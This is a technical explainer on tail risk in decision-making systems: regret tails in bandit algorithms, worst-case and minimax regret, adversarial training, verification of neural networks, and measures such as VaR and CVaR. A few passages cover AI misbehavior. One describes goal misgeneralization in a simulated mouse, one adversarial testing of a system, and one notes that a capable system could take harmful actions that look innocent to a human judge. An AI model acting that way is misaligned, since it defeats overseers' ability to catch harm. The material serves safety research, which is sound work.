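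Over a million steps, the chance of playing the wrong arm at least half the time is therefore on the order of one in a million. This estimate is crude because the theorem holds only on a logarithmic scale, so it gives the power of x but not the constant in front. The same event has an estimated chance of 1 in 500,000 if x is measured in plays of the wrong arm, and 1 in 50,000 if x is measured in units of regret. The theorem does rule out a chance that shrinks like 1/T² or e^(−T). In Fan and Glynn's simulations with these two arms, the exponent was already close to −1 at a horizon of 7,000 steps.

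A tail of about 1/x is the heaviest an algorithm can have if its expected regret is logarithmic. By Markov's inequality, the probability that regret exceeds x is at most expected regret divided by x, so an algorithm with a heavier tail, such as 1/√x, could not have logarithmic expected regret.

Such failures barely affect the mean but dominate measures that give large values more weight. A failure that causes regret of 100,000 with a chance of one in a million adds 0.1 to expected regret. With 100 million steps, the regret from a failure is 100 times as large and its chance a hundredth as large, so it still adds 0.1. But it adds a million to the average squared regret, compared with 10,000 at the shorter horizon. More generally, Fan and Glynn show that the average of regret raised to the power 1 + δ grows roughly at least as fast as T^δ, for any δ above zero.

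### How the best arm gets lost

An algorithm can settle on the wrong arm because it overrates that arm or because it underrates the best one. The algorithm keeps playing an overrated arm, so only an unusually lucky streak lasting a large share of all T steps could hide the arm's true mean. An underrated arm gets few further plays, so a short run of bad luck at the start can be enough to hide its true mean. Fan and Glynn prove that when regret is large, the inferior arms' average rewards are almost always close to their true means, so the error is in the estimate for the best arm.

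Their proof uses a change of measure, which means calculating a probability in one problem by way of another. Take the true problem, in which the best arm has mean μ_1 and the second-best μ_2, and imagine a second problem in which the first arm's mean is some z below μ_2. There, the algorithm plays the first arm about ln T / d(z, μ_2) times and spends almost all its remaining steps on the second arm, which is correct. In the true problem, the first arm produces a similar record by bad luck with a probability of about e^(−n × d(z, μ_1)), where n is the number of plays. The algorithm sees only the record, so it neglects the arm in this case too. Substituting for n gives a probability of about

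T^(−d(z, μ_1) / d(z, μ_2))

for any choice of z. In the two-arm example over a million steps:

- If z = −0.1, the best arm must do badly for about 2,760 plays, and the exponent is −4.
- If z = −1, about 28 plays are enough, and the exponent is −1.21.
- If z = −2, about 7 plays are enough, and the exponent is −1.10.

As z falls further, the exponent approaches −1. The most likely way for the algorithm to lose the best arm is therefore to get a few very low rewards from it early on. The algorithm cannot detect the error from its own record, because the record looks the same as that of an arm that really is bad.

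For the same reason, the expected regret of these algorithms cannot be lower. If an algorithm tested inferior arms less often, the chance of abandoning the best arm in some problems would shrink more slowly than 1/T, and expected regret in those problems would grow like a power of T.

### Rewards that escape the condition

The theorem requires a condition that Fan and Glynn call discrimination equivalence: for any two means μ_1 > μ_2, some z brings the ratio d(z, μ_1) / d(z, μ_2) as close to 1 as desired. Normal distributions with a known variance meet this condition because z can be as low as one likes.

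When rewards are either 0 or 1, however, the ratio cannot fall below ln(1 − μ_1) / ln(1 − μ_2), where μ_1 and μ_2 are the success rates of the better and worse arms. This is because the worst possible record is all zeros, and a long run of zeros is less likely from an arm that succeeds 50% of the time than from one that succeeds 40% of the time. For these two arms the bound is 1.36, and the chance that KL-UCB loses the best arm over a million steps is about 1 in 140 million, again ignoring constants. With success rates of 50% and 49%, the exponent is back to about −1.03, though confusing such similar arms loses little reward per step.

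A family of reward distributions can have a lower limit and still meet the condition, as Fan and Glynn show for one built from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For families of this kind with a lower limit, whether the condition holds depends on whether the lowest value itself has a positive probability.

All of these classes are parametric, meaning that the mean alone determines the distribution. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes. One contains every distribution whose rewards lie between two fixed limits. Another contains every distribution for which the average of |reward|^(1+ε) stays below a known bound, which allows heavy-tailed rewards. The paper generalizes KL-UCB to these classes and proves that the resulting algorithm's regret tail is no heavier than 1/x on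 the logarithmic scale.

Neither class is discrimination equivalent. The class with fixed limits includes the 0-or-1 arms just described. The moment-bounded class can include an arm whose reward is always exactly 1, and the ratio for that arm is infinite because it can never produce a run of low rewards.

Fan and Glynn's argument therefore does not imply a 1/x tail for these classes, but nobody has shown that the tail is lighter. Panda and Agrawal's upper bound still has an exponent of −1. They close the gap between their upper bound and Fan and Glynn's lower bound only for rewards that take finitely many known values.

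### Wrong assumptions and extra exploration

The results so far require the algorithm to have a correct model of the rewards. If KL-UCB instead assumes normal rewards with variance σ² when the true variance is σ_0², Fan and Glynn prove that the tail exponent becomes −σ²/σ_0². If the true variance is even slightly larger than assumed, the tail is heavier than 1/x and expected regret grows like a power of T. As the true variance increases, that power approaches 1, so expected regret becomes nearly linear in T.

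Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect. If the algorithm treats rewards as independent but a fraction β of each reward's deviation from the mean carries over to the arm's next reward, the tail is at least as heavy as one with exponent −(1 − β)/(1 + β). Fan and Glynn's simulations suggest this exponent is accurate.

They also show how to make the tail lighter. KL-UCB's exploration depends on a term that grows like ln t, where t is the current step. Multiplying this term by 1 + b makes the algorithm explore 1 + b times as much, which changes the tail exponent from −1 to −(1 + b) but also raises expected regret by a factor of 1 + b. No algorithm can get such a light tail throughout the class with a smaller increase in expected regret. With normal rewards, the extra exploration also keeps expected regret logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the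 assumed one.

The table applies these formulas to normally distributed rewards over a million steps. The probabilities omit constant factors, so only their rough size is meaningful.

| Case | Tail exponent | Chance of mostly playing the wrong arm | Growth of expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | −1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | ln T |
| True variance 1.5 times the assumed one | −0.67 | 1 in 10,000 | about T^0.33 |
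| Half of each deviation carries over | −0.33 | 1 in 100 | about T^0.67 |
| True variance 4 times the assumed one | −0.25 | 1 in 32 | about T^0.75 |
| Correct model, twice the exploration | −2 | 1 in 10^12 | ln T, with twice the constant |

Doubling the exploration in the running example raises expected regret from about 276 to about 553 but reduces the chance of failure a millionfold. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, especially since a developer rarely knows the variance exactly.

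### Algorithms designed for a light tail

Even with extra exploration, the tail shrinks only like a power of x. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) call a tail light if the probability of linear regret shrinks exponentially in some power of T. They prove that an algorithm cannot have a light tail if its expected regret on each fixed problem grows more slowly than every power of T. This rules out a light tail for any algorithm with logarithmic expected regret.

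An algorithm can make very large regret unlikely if it has a weaker goal, which is to keep expected regret as low as possible in the worst case over all problems. Expected regret over T rounds must then grow like √T, because the gap between the arms may be too small to detect quickly. Simchi-Levi and colleagues keep this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and reduce the chance of linear regret to about e^(−c√T) for some constant c. Standard algorithms add a bonus to each arm's average reward that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of times the arm has been played. The new bonus is √(T/n) times as large, so the algorithm explores far more at the start, but the bonus shrinks faster, like 1/n.

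The cost is highest on easy problems. In the two-arm example, a version that drops an arm once the two confidence intervals separate would need roughly 74,000 plays of the inferior arm, with a regret of about 7,400 instead of 276. (This sets the design's tuning parameter to 1; a smaller value would lower the cost.)

They also ran 5,000 simulations per setting with T = 500 and two arms with mean rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. Under the standard algorithms, a visible cluster of runs had a total reward of only about 100, the amount expected from playing the worse arm throughout. The new design had almost no such runs. Its best average reward was 393, against 390 for the best standard algorithm. All the settings understated the noise in the rewards, so the cluster is partly the result of a wrong model. With four arms and a poorly chosen parameter, the new design did clearly worse on average than the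 standard one.

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) shows that there are intermediate options. If expected regret on each fixed problem is allowed to grow like T^β over T steps, the chance of linear regret can shrink like e^(−T^β) but no faster, ignoring constants and logarithms. Knowing T in advance helps. With β = 1/4 and a million steps, the exponent is about −32 for any sufficiently large regret if the algorithm is given T. If it is not, the exponent for a regret of 10,000 is only about −10.

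Good prior knowledge may make it possible to reduce rare large regret without raising the average. *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (2023) studies a version of Thompson sampling that updates its beliefs less strongly than the standard version. In a simulated case where the initial beliefs favored the best arm, weaker updating lowered the 95th percentile of regret from 59.2 to 41.2, while mean regret stayed around 22. Without trustworthy initial beliefs, weaker updating still made the tail lighter but raised mean regret.

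The same tradeoff appears in problems where actions affect later states. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) studies a system that runs for K episodes and starts afresh after each. Raising a parameter α, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the system's exploration bonuses larger. The bound on expected regret grows like K^α, while the range of regret over which the tail provably falls as fast as a normal distribution's extends to about K^((1+α)/2). For a million episodes and α = 0.5, the bound is about 1,000 and the range extends to about 32,000, ignoring other factors.

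All this work keeps the usual definition of regret and studies how regret varies between runs. Other researchers change the definition, for example by comparing policies on their conditional value at risk, which a later section discusses.

### Expected regret as evidence of safety

Suppose a developer proves that a system's expected regret over a million steps is at most 276, and a regulator considers a regret of 50,000 or more unacceptable. By Markov's inequality, the chance of an unacceptable run is therefore at most 276 / 50,000, or about 1 in 180. To get that limit down to one in a million by the same argument, the developer would have to prove that expected regret is at most 0.05.

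The true chance may be far below 1 in 180, but that depends on the model of the rewards. If the rewards' standard deviation is twice what the developer assumed, the chance is around 1 in 32 and the bound of 276 is false. A company that runs 10,000 such systems independently could then expect about 300 to fail. If the model were right, the chance of even one failure would be 1%.

A high-probability bound is better evidence but has a similar weakness. As Khodadadian and Moharrami point out, a statement such as "with probability 99%, regret is at most 500" describes a single point of the distribution. It does not limit regret in the remaining 1% of runs, and the developer often has to choose the 99% before designing the algorithm. The regulator should ask for a bound on the chance that regret exceeds 50,000, and ask how that bound changes when the rewards are noisier or more correlated than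 assumed.

Few AI systems attain the Lai–Robbins bound exactly, so the 1/x law does not predict their failure rates. It does prove that a system can have both excellent average performance and a heavy tail, and that in some problems excellent average performance makes a heavy tail unavoidable. In a bandit problem, a regret of 50,000 takes half a million small mistakes, so someone monitoring the system from outside has time to intervene, which they would not have if a single mistake were irreparable.

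## Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

The guarantees for bandit algorithms hold only if the developer has a correct model of the rewards. A developer who doubts the model can instead list the conditions the system might meet and ask how much harm it could do under the worst of them. This list is the uncertainty set. Its members can be environments, inputs or probability distributions. The worst-case loss of a policy π over an uncertainty set U is

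W(π) = the highest value of loss(π, e) for any e in U

where loss(π, e) is the policy's expected loss under condition e. In robust optimization, the designer picks the policy with the smallest W(π). Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, trace this worst-case view back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

The rule requires no probabilities for the members of U, which helps with rare disasters, whose probabilities nobody knows. But the designer must decide what counts as a condition. If U contains only policy B's usual environment, B's worst-case loss is its mean loss there, 0.1. If each possible outcome counts as a separate condition, B's worst-case loss is 1,000, however unlikely a loss of that size is.

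### Inputs, dynamics and distributions

The best-known uncertainty sets consist of slightly altered inputs. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call a classifier ε-robust at an input if its answer stays the same for every input within distance ε. For images, ε often limits how much each color value may change. A limit of 8/255 allows each value to move up or down by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

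Robustness in this sense guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong. If a car's software confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, it may do so for every image in the set. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model is both correct and robust. The set excludes larger changes, including ordinary ones such as a new camera angle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for indoor robots that covers camera movement, but its examples of allowed movements are only 0.01 millimeters and 0.00025 degrees.

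When a system acts over many steps, the uncertainty is often about how the world will respond. In a robust Markov decision process, each pair of state and action has a set of possible probability distributions over the next state, and an adversary picks one at every step. Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that developers usually use this model because they train a system in a simulator but want it to work in the real world, so they allow for any dynamics within a certain distance of the simulator's.

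Suppose a robot can cross a ledge or take a detour. The detour has a loss of 20, a fall has a loss of 1,000, and the chance of falling in the simulator is 1%. The expected loss on the ledge is 10, so a designer who trusts the simulator sends the robot across. If the uncertainty set includes chances of falling up to 3%, the worst-case expected loss on the ledge is 30, and the robust policy takes the detour. With a limit of 1.5%, the worst-case expected loss is 15, and the robot crosses. This guarantees an expected loss of at most 15 only if the true chance of falling is within the limit, so it does not cover an icy ledge where the chance is 5%. Even without ice, it permits an average of 15 falls per 1,000 crossings.

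In distributionally robust optimization, the set contains probability distributions, usually all those within some distance of the one the evaluator has observed. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. The method prepares for distribution shift by guaranteeing a limit on the average loss under every distribution in the set.

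Kurtz and van Parys use the example of choosing a site for a delivery hub when each customer's frustration is the square of their distance from it. If the set allows a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 km, an adversary can move one customer in 10,000 by 100 km, which adds about 1 to the average loss. Moving one in a million by 10,000 km uses the same allowance and adds about 100. If nothing limits how far away customers can live, the worst-case loss is infinite for every site, so it can't be used to choose between them. If the loss were the distance instead of its square, the same allowance could add at most 0.01.

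Other sets limit how much the probability of each outcome can rise. Conditional value at risk, a tail measure defined in the next section, is the worst-case expected loss over such a set. An event with zero probability in the original distribution has zero probability in every distribution in the set, so the worst case excludes any unprecedented failure that the original distribution omits.

Choosing the size of the set is difficult in all these cases. If the data are independent samples from the right distribution, statistical methods can give a size at which the set contains the truth with, say, 95% probability. Neural networks are often accurate, but Kurtz and van Parys point out that the proven limits on their errors, if such limits exist at all, are far larger than the typical error. A set large enough to be safe may therefore be too large to be useful.

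### Minimax regret

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a less conservative rule. For each environment in the set, the designer calculates a policy's regret relative to the best policy for that environment. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose there are two environments and two policies, P and Q:

| Policy | Loss in environment 1 | Loss in environment 2 | Worst-case loss | Largest regret |
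|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 0 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

P has the smaller worst-case loss, but in environment 1 it loses 10 more than the minimum possible. Q never loses more than 1 above the minimum in any environment, so minimax regret selects Q. If the losses are sums of money, most people would probably prefer Q too.

Suppose that any loss above 10.5 is a catastrophe, for instance because the company goes bankrupt. Q causes a catastrophe in environment 2 and P does not, but Q's regret there is only 1. If the designer assigned bankruptcy a loss of 1,000 instead of 11, Q's largest regret would be 990 and the rule would select P. Minimax regret therefore avoids a catastrophe only if the designer has assigned it a large enough loss, as with policy B's mean.

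Adding a policy that nobody would use can also change the rule's choice. If the options include a policy R that loses 100 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, the best loss in environment 2 falls to 0. Q's largest regret then rises to 11 while P's stays at 10, so the rule selects P instead of Q. Worst-case loss avoids this problem because a policy's W(π) does not depend on the alternatives.

Because regret subtracts the best achievable loss, it also excludes any harm that no policy could have prevented. In the hub example, moving one customer in a million by 10,000 km shifts the customers' average position by only 0.01 km. Moving the hub by that much would lower the average loss by 0.0001, so regret is tiny, although the loss can be enormous. Regret is therefore a reasonable measure for choosing between sites, but it is misleading for deciding whether to open a hub at all, unless "do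 nothing" is among the policies compared.

In the same example, with customers confined to a limited region, Kurtz and van Parys find that the site with the smallest worst-case regret has a higher worst-case loss than the site a planner would choose by trusting the predictions, whatever the size of the uncertainty set. Minimax regret gives as much weight to missed gains in favorable scenarios as to extra losses in bad ones, so it can give up protection in the bad scenarios for a better result in the favorable ones.

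### Regret relative to the best guaranteed result

An intermediate approach compares the system with the best result that anyone could have guaranteed in advance. Appel and Kosoy do this for a system that learns as it goes. In each of T rounds, the system picks an action, observes an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The actual distribution can be any in the set, and can change in response to the system's earlier behavior. For a self-driving car, the model could be precise about the brakes but only set limits on how other drivers behave. Appel and Kosoy consider this more realistic than assuming that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly.

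An action's guaranteed value is its lowest expected reward over all distributions in its set. Let V be the highest guaranteed value of any action. Regret is then T × V minus the system's expected total reward in the worst environment the model allows.

If one action gives an average reward of at least 0.7 and another could give anything from 0 to 1, V is 0.7. A system that receives 0.7 per round has zero regret, even if the second action would have given 0.9 all along. But several models can be true at once. If the system's list also includes a true, more specific model in which the second action gives at least 0.9, a system with low regret on every model must receive close to 0.9.

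Regret against the best policy in hindsight would be a stricter standard, but it can be unachievable. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier proof that, in some robust Markov decision processes, this kind of regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

Their bounds depend on a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward per round a system must give up, even with the best choice of actions, when it cannot distinguish between models that differ by less than ε. The upper bound on regret is about 2T times this coefficient, plus terms for errors in the system's predictions, and the relevant ε shrinks roughly like 1/√T. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, regret grows like √T. If it is proportional to √ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4), and no algorithm can do better than about √T. Over a million rounds, these lower and upper bounds are about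 1,000 and 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The gap between the two bounds is wide, but together they determine which problems a system can learn, meaning that it can keep regret below some power of T with an exponent less than 1. This is possible if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the system's prediction errors grow slowly enough, and impossible if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

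For robust Markov decision processes with T episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, they obtain a total regret of about H × √(S³ × A × T). With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the average regret per episode is roughly 0.6 after a million episodes and 0.06 after 100 million, where the most a system could earn per episode is about 1. They do not know whether an efficient algorithm can achieve this rate.

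Like other sublinear bounds for systems that restart after each episode, this bound gives little protection against catastrophes. The model also determines how demanding the comparison is. If the model allows every action to end in ruin, V is 0 and any behavior has zero regret.

Kurtz and van Parys also compare one worst case with another, but for decisions made once. Their "adversarial regret" is a policy's worst-case loss over a set minus the smallest worst-case loss that any policy achieves over that set. They look for a policy that keeps this gap small for every size of set, so that nobody has to choose one size. Suppose the smaller set contains only environment 1 from the earlier table and the larger set contains both environments. P's gaps are then 10 and 0, and Q's are 0 and 1. This rule would again select Q, whose worst-case loss crosses the catastrophe threshold.

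### Training on the situations with the most regret

Minimax regret has a clear advantage when the danger is that a system learns the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simulated mouse that is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to run to the corner. It would then run there just as competently when the cheese is somewhere else, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

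Suppose the return in each maze is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that ignores the cheese and always goes to the corner can lose at most 1 in each of those mazes, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore produce this mouse, and it may fail in almost every maze in a new set.

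Minimax regret rules this out. Because the mouse sees the layout, some policy has zero regret in every maze. A policy whose largest expected regret is at most 0.01 therefore has an expected regret of at most 0.01 on average over any mixture of mazes it might meet later. Minimizing worst-case loss doesn't guarantee this. If one maze has no route to the cheese, every policy scores 0 there, so all policies have the same worst case and training on this objective gives the mouse nothing to learn. Regret in that maze is zero for every policy, so training to minimize the largest regret can concentrate on mazes where the mouse could do better.

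Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by training mice in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in the second it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests and may learn to hoard keys. They varied the share of revealing levels, in which the wrong goal leads to different behavior, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They tested each trained mouse on 256 revealing levels.

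Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. It produced mice with the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of the mixture in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The regret-based methods repeatedly estimate the mouse's regret on many levels and train it on those with the highest estimates. In the corner world, all of them worked with 1% revealing levels, and some worked with lower shares. ACCEL, the most flexible method, also makes random edits to levels. When given the exact best return for each level, it succeeded in all three worlds at every share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

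In practice, nobody knows the best possible return, so the realistic version estimates it as the highest return the mouse has achieved on that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key world. Chests are scarce in the revealing levels there, so the mouse rarely earned a high return by chance. Its highest return on those levels was therefore low, which made its estimated regret small and kept them out of training.

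The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels and that training can reach them. Like the bandit guarantees, it bounds only expected regret, so a bound of 0.01 still allows a 1% chance of complete failure in a maze.

### Searching for the worst case

The regret-based methods search for bad levels because there are too many to check, and neural networks also have too many possible inputs to check. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each value can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are about 10^3,780 possible images.

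Adversarial training replaces the full check with a search. The search starts from a training image and changes the pixels step by step to increase the loss, staying within the allowed distance. Training then reduces the loss on the altered image, and the process repeats. The search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out, so training may be minimizing a number well below the true worst case. Many defenses have looked strong until someone tried a better attack.

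The same idea applies to systems that act over many steps. In an idealized version, developers would run the system in every possible simulated environment before each real episode, and a judge would review the records. Whenever the judge found a catastrophe, the developers would add that record to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. If the system learns competently, it eventually stops causing catastrophes in any of these environments. The simulated disasters harm nobody, so the system can learn from them without the traps that make learning by trial and error fail.

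There are too many possible environments to search exhaustively. If the system receives one of two possible observations at each step, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, sequences of 100 observations. Developers can instead test the system in a game against a second AI system, the adversary, which acts as the environment and wins if the record shows a catastrophe. Both systems then train on each of the adversary's wins. Once the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row, the first system acts in the real world. Developers hope that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real environment will not either.

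That hope requires an adversary that can create situations at least as difficult as those that arise in reality, and it requires that some policy can avoid catastrophe in every environment. If the judge looked only at outcomes, no policy could pass, because in some imaginable environments disaster happens whatever the system does. The judge must therefore flag only records in which the events were plausible and the system made a terrible decision. A human judge may be able to do this for a self-driving car, but a more capable system could take harmful actions that look innocent.

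### A failed search and a proof

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) show that standard attacks can miss a network's failures. They trained 26 networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs by a narrow margin while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted failure it found, which left 206 known failures that the attacks had missed. Because these failures are artificial, they do not indicate how often ordinary training produces hidden ones, but they do show that a failed attack does not prove a network safe. A failed search can still be evidence about how rare failures are, which a later section discusses.

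A certificate is a proof that no failure exists within the set. Most leading tools obtain one by calculating, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value for every input in the set. If the correct class's range of scores lies entirely above every other class's range, the model classifies every input in the set correctly.

The ranges are often too wide. Suppose a neuron subtracts one value from another, and both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, even if the two values are always equal and their true difference is 0. When the ranges are inconclusive, the tool splits the set into smaller parts and checks each one. Settling every case is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

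Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to be easy to certify by limiting the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the highest class score exceeds the second highest by a margin m, no change to the input smaller than m / (L√2) in straight-line distance can alter the answer. In their example, a network with L = 1 has a margin of 0.34 for an image, which gives a certified distance of 0.24. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 for the same image, but a change of only 0.07 can eliminate it. Calculating the certificate takes a single run of the network, so a system could do it for each new input after deployment.

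A third method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on them. It works with any classifier, but the certificate holds only with high probability because it relies on a sample of votes.

### How far certification reaches

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. In the main track of the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 tasks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The best tool settled 3,164 tasks, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. But many tasks involve small networks, and the competitors propose some of the tasks.

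The same report gives results for image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable. The table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy in each setting. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a tool proved that the network's answer is correct throughout the set. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs.

| Images and allowed change per color value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
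|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

In the first row, the tool found counterexamples for about 11% of the images, on top of the 16.5% that the network got wrong without any changes. A wider network had slightly higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%), but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%, and 14.3% of its cases remained undecided. Some of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy therefore reflects the limits of the tools.

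For a given network, robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which a better proof method can only raise, and accuracy under attack, which a better attack can only lower. Brau and colleagues report 74% for the best result against known attacks on CIFAR-10.

Network size is no longer the main obstacle to certification, at least for specially designed networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz certification to image models with a billion parameters. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to certify. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so there is no fixed limit on how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

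The competition's language benchmark shows how narrow a certificate for text can be. It tests classifiers that recognize, for example, when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a two-layer network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The benchmark's designers generate variations of a sentence and draw a box around the resulting lists. The tools then try to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model, or rephrasings whose lists fall outside the box.

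Verification software can also contain errors. Zhou and colleagues found bugs in three leading tools when they tested them on networks with planted failures. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although more than 1.58% of the set had adversarial examples within the certified distance, so some of the certificates were wrong. Rounding is a common source of such errors, because the theorems concern exact numbers and computers work with approximate ones. Ladner and colleagues set a longer-term goal for tools to produce proofs of their positive results that a separate program could check.

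## Measures of the bad tail

Tail-risk measures account for both the size and the probability of bad outcomes, whereas worst-case loss ignores how likely each condition is. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) surveys the use of tail-risk measures in machine learning as alternatives to the average loss.

### Three measures and five rankings

Let L be a policy's loss on one use, and let α be the tail level, meaning the share of worst outcomes. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss at which that share begins:

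VaR_α(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) is at least 1 − α

VaR is therefore a quantile, such as the delivery robot's 30 minutes at the worst 5%.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within the worst share:

CVaR_α(L) = VaR_α(L) + E[max(L − VaR_α(L), 0)] / α

Here E is the expected value. The second term is the average amount by which losses in the tail exceed the VaR. Many papers give the complement of the tail level, so their "99% CVaR" is the average of the worst 1% of losses.

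The entropic risk measure has no cut-off. It weights every loss exponentially, with a parameter γ > 0 for how strongly:

Ent_γ(L) = ln(E[e^(γL)]) / γ

With γ = 0.01, a loss of 20 gets about 1.2 times the weight of a loss of 0, and a loss of 1,000 gets about 22,000 times as much. Taking the logarithm and dividing by γ converts the result back into units of loss, so a policy that always loses 1 has an entropic risk of 1. For policy B, the expected value inside the logarithm is 0.9999 + 0.0001 × 22,026 = 3.20. Its logarithm is 1.16, and dividing by 0.01 gives an entropic risk of 116.

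The table shows these measures for the three policies from the first section. Policy A always loses 1, B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000, and C has a 2% chance of losing 20.

| Measure | A | B | C | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | B, C, A |
| VaR, worst 1% | 1 | 0 | 20 | B, A, C |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 10 | 20 | A, B, C |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.01 | 1 | 116 | 0.44 | C, A, B |
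| Maximum | 1 | 1,000 | 20 | A, C, B |

The five measures rank the three policies in five different orders. The entropic measure with γ = 0.003 produces the only remaining order, C, B, A. A developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results can therefore justify any ranking of these policies. A regulator should fix both the measure and its parameter before anyone sees the results.

### How each measure treats a rare disaster

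B fails in 0.01% of its uses, so the worst 1% of its outcomes begins at a loss of 0. Its VaR would still be 0 if each failure caused a loss of a million instead of 1,000. Holland and Tanabe's survey helps explain why. The mean, VaR and CVaR are all weighted averages of the quantiles of the loss distribution. The mean weights every quantile equally, while CVaR weights those in the tail equally and ignores the rest. VaR puts all its weight on one quantile, so the size of any worse loss doesn't affect it.

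This makes VaR dangerous as a training objective. C has a VaR of 20 at the worst 1%. A policy with a 0.9% chance of losing a million has a VaR of 0, so a system that minimizes VaR would prefer it to C.

CVaR does include B's failure but averages it with many harmless outcomes. On average, only one in 100 of the uses in B's worst 1% is a failure, and the other 99 have a loss of 0. The result is 1,000 / 100 = 10, half of C's 20, although C never loses more than 20. The order of the policies changes with the tail level:

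- Above 40%, it is B, C, A, as for the mean.
- Between 10% and 40%, it is B, A, C.
- Between 0.5% and 10%, it is A, B, C.
- Below 0.5%, it is A, C, B, as for the maximum.

A tail level of 1% is common but a poor choice for evaluating failures that occur once in 10,000 uses. At a tail level of 0.01%, B's CVaR is the full 1,000, but the evaluator then has to estimate an average over very rare events.

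If the loss records only whether a catastrophe happened, CVaR provides almost no information beyond the mean. For a loss of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, CVaR is p/α when p is below α, so it ranks policies by their probability of failure, as the mean does. CVaR is 1 for all policies with p at or above α, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Holland and Tanabe cite a related result for classifiers: minimizing the CVaR of the zero-one loss is equivalent to minimizing the error rate.

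The entropic measure depends heavily on the size of the loss assigned to the disaster. Doubling B's rare loss to 2,000 raises its entropic risk from 116 to 1,079. The probability matters much less once the loss is large. With γ = 0.01, making a failure ten times rarer lowers the entropic risk by at most 230, whatever the size of the loss. If the rare loss is 10,000, the entropic risk is about 9,079 when the probability is 1 in 10,000 and about 8,849 when it is 1 in 100,000.

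Liang and Luo (2022) explain in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* that, for small γ, the entropic risk is approximately the mean plus γ/2 times the variance. With γ = 0.01, the approximation is accurate for C, where it gives 0.44, but for B it gives 0.6 when the actual value is 116. Someone who treats the entropic measure as a penalty on variance will therefore badly underestimate its response to rare disasters.

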